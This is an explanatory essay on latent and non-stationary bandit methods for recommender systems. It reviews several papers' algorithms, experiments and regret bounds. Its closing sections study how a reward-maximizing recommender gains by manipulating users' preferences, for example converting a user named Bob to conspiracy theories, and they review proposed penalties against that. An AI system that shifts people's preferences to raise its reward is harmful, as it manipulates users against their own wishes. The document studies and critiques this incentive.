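In a latent bandit, the learner knows how each type of user responds to each recommendation but not which type the current user is. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020) prove in *Latent Bandits Revisited* that when the user's type stays fixed, regret grows roughly as √(MT) over T rounds with M types, while an ordinary bandit learner with K arms can't guarantee better than about √(KT). With 1,000 films as the arms and five types of user, √(MT) is about 14 times smaller than √(KT).

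*Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020), by the same researchers, lets the mode change. The learner first uses past data to estimate how users respond in each mode. During the interaction, it updates its belief about the current mode with the HM-MDP filter, using the user's response to each recommendation as evidence instead of a state transition. If the learner sees some features before it acts, such as which films are available, the probability of each response depends on those too.

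Hong and colleagues use Thompson sampling to choose each recommendation. The learner draws one mode at random from its belief and recommends whatever is best in that mode. If it gives comedy a probability of 0.9 and documentaries 0.1, it recommends a documentary one time in ten. It therefore experiments often when its belief is spread across several modes and rarely when one mode has most of the probability, without a separate rule for exploration.

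This experimentation lowers the immediate reward. If the right genre earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, always recommending comedy earns 0.9 per round on average at this belief, while Thompson sampling earns 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Thompson sampling also doesn't calculate the value of information. It takes only actions that are best in some mode, so it would never probe in the earlier guessing game, however small the penalty for probing. Similarly, a recommender that used it would never ask "What are you in the mood for?" if asking earned less than a good recommendation in every mode.

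A second version of the method allows for errors in the model learned in advance. It keeps a joint belief over the mode and the model, so it can correct its estimate of what comedy fans like while serving one. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of past modes, so Hong and colleagues use a particle filter in which each particle represents one possible sequence. This practical version takes the action with the best weighted average over the particles, so it isn't quite the Thompson sampling method that they analyze.

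### Two simulated tests

The first test had five arms, five modes and 2,000 rounds. Hong and colleagues drew each arm's average reward in each mode at random between 0 and 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At these settings, it takes only about seven pulls on average to raise the odds of the true mode against another mode tenfold.

They compared their method with two bandit learners that restart when they detect a change, and with Exp3.S, which guards against the worst possible pattern of changes. The mode switched every 200 rounds in one test and at random with probability 0.0025 per round in another. They describe the random switches as occurring every 200 rounds on average, but that probability implies 400. Their method clearly did best in both tests. When the model given to the learner contained errors, the version of their method that allowed for errors did better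 than the one that didn't.

The two restarting learners were at a large disadvantage because they had no model of the modes and had to relearn all five arms after each alarm. Their detector compared an arm's total reward over two consecutive blocks of 50 rounds, and its threshold corresponds to a change of about 0.3 in average reward per round. Two average rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by less than that about half the time. Exp3.S is a fairer comparison because it was also given the true average rewards for each mode, and it still did worse.

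The second test used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. Hong and colleagues kept only users and films with at least 200 ratings each, which left 1,353 users and 1,124 films. They used half the ratings to build the learner's model and the other half to simulate responses, filling in missing ratings by matrix completion, which estimates them from the known ones. They then sorted the users into five clusters of similar taste.

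The experiment simulated changing interests with "superusers", each made up of one person picked at random from each of five clusters. A superuser behaves like one of these people at a time, and the mode determines which. In each round, the learner chose among 20 films, one from each of 20 randomly drawn genres, and received a noisy version of the current person's estimated rating. Over 100 superusers, the model-based methods again did clearly better than learners with change detectors, especially early on. The version that could correct its model pulled ahead later.

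The test uses real people's tastes but simulates changes in interest by switching from one person to another every few hundred films. It therefore shows how well the method tracks switches of the kind it assumes, not whether real users' interests change this way.

The published switching formula also has two apparent errors. It gives the probability of staying in a mode as 1 − p and sets p to 0.9975, so the user would change in almost every round. The stated average of about 400 rounds between changes requires p = 0.0025. Another part of the formula, with a weight of 0.1, should make switches between similar people more likely. As printed, it favors switches between dissimilar people and causes a switch about every 12 rounds on average, whatever p is. A missing minus sign would explain this. The results are unaffected if the experiment used the intended values, but the paper alone doesn't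 show whether it did.

### A regret bound that says nothing

Hong and colleagues prove that their method's regret over T rounds grows no faster than

T^(2/3) √(M L log T)

where L = 1 + pT is one plus the largest number of switches to expect if the mode changes with probability at most p per round. If p is constant, L grows in proportion to T, so the bound grows at least as fast as T^(7/6). But when no single round can lose more than 1 point, total regret can't exceed T. The bound therefore permits any result at all, including that of a learner that always makes the worst choice.

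The bound is informative only if switches become rarer as the horizon gets longer, so that their total number grows more slowly than T^(2/3). Hong and colleagues consider this a safe assumption because changes are rare in many applications, but a user who changes interests every 400 rounds doesn't change them less often when the designer plans for a longer horizon. Even at the settings of the first test, the bound is about 2,400 points if we take its unstated constant to be 1, although only 2,000 rounds were played.

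A better proof could not fix this completely, because the benchmark is a player who always sees the mode. At a constant switching rate, regret against such a player generally grows in proportion to T. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (Trella, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same can happen when a hidden state drifts continuously. In at least one such problem, no learner can avoid linear regret against a player who sees the state. The paper therefore compares its method with a player who knows the model but only the state's expected value, much as in regime-switching bandits. Against this player, the method's regret grows roughly as k√T, where k is the number of past values of the state that influence the next one.

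### Users who learn from each other

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, so a change in one user's taste can spoil the recommendations for others. If two people have agreed about films for years and one person's taste changes, that person's new ratings will make the system's predictions for the other less accurate.

Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, study this problem when the system can recommend each item to a user only once. The system can't keep repeating a success, as a gambler can with a good arm, so it has to learn from other users. At random times, their method shows the same random items to many users and groups those who respond alike. Users who have moved to a different group stop influencing the recommendations until the method restarts, which it does at regular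 intervals. The designer has to supply a limit on the number of changes in advance.

In tests on real data, Huleihel and colleagues found that their method did better than methods that assume fixed tastes, even when users' tastes didn't change. This result, which they call surprising, suggests that some of the benefit comes from regrouping users regularly rather than from detecting changes.

### When recommendations change the user

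The latent bandit, like the HM-MDP, assumes that actions don't affect the mode, which is often wrong for users. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that customers who see too many unsuitable recommendations may begin to ignore all of them, which their model doesn't capture. Trella and colleagues mention health apps whose users tire of frequent notifications.

The dynamic contextual MDPs of Tennenholtz and colleagues allow for such effects, but learning an arbitrary dependence on the past is hopeless, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially. They therefore study a special case, the logistic version, in which each past event adds to a running score for each mode and its effect then fades:

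g_(t+1) = α g_t + f(s_t, a_t, x_t)

Here f is the effect of the latest state s, action a and mode x, and α is between 0 and 1. If there are M + 1 modes, g contains M scores and the last mode has a fixed score of zero. The probability that mode i comes next is

exp(η g_i) / (1 + Σ exp(η g_m))

where η sets how strongly the scores matter and the sum runs over the M scores. This is the logistic rule, which turns any set of scores into probabilities.

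In their example, the mode is whether a user answers the system's question about an item, and the score is the user's engagement. Asking about an item the user likes adds β to engagement, asking about a disliked item subtracts β, and asking about an unfamiliar one adds nothing. Suppose α is 0.9, β and η are both 1, and engagement starts at zero, so the user answers with probability 50%. Three questions about liked items raise engagement to 2.71 and the probability of an answer to 94%, while three about disliked items lower the probability to 6%. If ten questions about unfamiliar items follow the three about liked ones, the probability falls back to 72%.

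Learning a user's tastes involves a trade-off. Questions about items the user is already known to like provide no new information, but they keep the user willing to answer the questions that do.

Although the agent sees all past modes, it doesn't know the function f, so it can't calculate the engagement score. It also has to choose each question before it knows whether the user will answer. If the agent knew f, it could calculate the scores exactly, and the current state and the scores would contain everything relevant about the past. The scores would then play the role that the belief plays in an HM-MDP.

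Tennenholtz and colleagues give a method that estimates f from past episodes and, to encourage exploration, plans with the most favorable values consistent with the data. Searching all combinations of extreme values would take 2^M checks, but they prove that M are enough, because the best combination gives high scores to modes whose value is above some threshold and low scores to the rest.

Over K episodes, this method's regret relative to the best policy for the true model grows as √K, but the bound also includes the episode length H to the fourth power. With 300 steps per episode and at most 1 point per step, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 7 × 10^14 episodes, even if we set every factor except H^4 and √K to 1.

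Tennenholtz and colleagues combined these ideas with MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans by tree search. They tested the resulting algorithm, DCZero, on simulated users built from MovieLens ratings. Each user had several possible sets of preferences, and the films recommended so far influenced which set applied. Users wanted more of what they had recently enjoyed in one version of the simulation and something different in the other. Each episode lasted 300 recommendations, each chosen from six films.

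With α = 0.99, DCZero outperformed ordinary MuZero and a MuZero agent that received the last 30 observations in both versions. Its lead grew with α, and the 30-observation agent did best only when α was 0.1. This may be because a short window contains almost everything relevant at α = 0.1, where the last two events carry 99% of the total weight. At α = 0.99, the last 30 events carry only about 26% of the weight in a long history. As in the tests by Hong and colleagues, the simulated users followed the kind of rule that the method assumes.

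### The incentive to change what users want

A system that can predict how its recommendations change users may do better at its objective by changing them. This seems harmless in the engagement example, where the system only keeps the user interested. But a system that maximizes clicks over a long period can also get more clicks by moving users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content is available for them or because people who hold them click more.

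*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The first such recommendation gets a reward of −100 by his current standards. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one gets +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third onward. If the system's objective is the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, its optimal policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him, against his original wishes.

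The system doesn't need an explicit model of Bob's mind to discover this. If it learns by reinforcement over long interactions, his changing preferences are another part of the environment that affects its reward. A planner that uses an HM-MDP has no incentive to change users' preferences, because in its model, actions can't affect the mode. It can still change them by accident, and it would wrongly treat the change as unrelated to its actions.

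One response is to make systems shortsighted, so that they gain nothing from changing a user's interests for later reward. This works in Bob's case, but no single horizon removes all harmful incentives. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait brings clicks now but makes users lose trust later, so a shortsighted system will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. They report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

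Another reply is to judge everything by the user's original preferences. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the system will try to keep him believing them, even if he later begins to change his mind.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead propose predicting a recommender's influence and penalizing it. They treat the user's preferences as part of a hidden state that recommendations can change. A neural network trained on past interactions outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, so the designer can simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender before deploying it.

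The designer compares the result with shifts considered safe, such as those that would occur if recommendations were random. For the items chosen under the new recommender, the penalty is

Σ (value under the shifted preferences − value under the safe preferences)

If a user ends up valuing a video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.4 without the influence, that video adds 0.5. The system can still get engagement by showing things the user would have liked anyway.

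In simulations, the learned model predicted preference shifts almost as well as the true rules did. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users toward one narrow set of preferences, and a shortsighted recommender did so less strongly. The penalized recommender avoided this and still generated engagement. These users were simulated, however, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Their method also penalizes good influence, such as a series of recommendations that teaches someone to enjoy opera.

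In their 2024 work, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, looking for one that allows good influence and rules out bad influence. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the user, before or after any possible change, would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. The researchers conclude that designers can't avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

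Influence can also help people who would otherwise get in each other's way. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) simulates drivers in Braess's paradox, where adding a road can make every journey slower because each driver has a reason to take it. A system that recommends routes can steer how the drivers learn, so that they settle on a better traffic pattern. The paper concedes that one could also describe this as confusing the drivers to manipulate them. In the main simulations, the system has exact information about how the drivers learn, which no real system has.

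Users influence recommenders too. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) studies people who choose what to click to change what the system shows them or others. It gives conditions under which coordinating these clicks makes recommendations better for some users and worse for none. Under common assumptions about recommenders' objectives, the platform also benefits.

This undermines the evidence that a system uses to infer hidden modes. In the earlier example, a click on a comedy tripled the odds that the user was in the mood for one. If documentary fans also click on 12% of comedies, perhaps to support a director they want others to discover, a click is no longer evidence of their mood. The filter would still triple the odds and would come to assign a high probability to the wrong mode.
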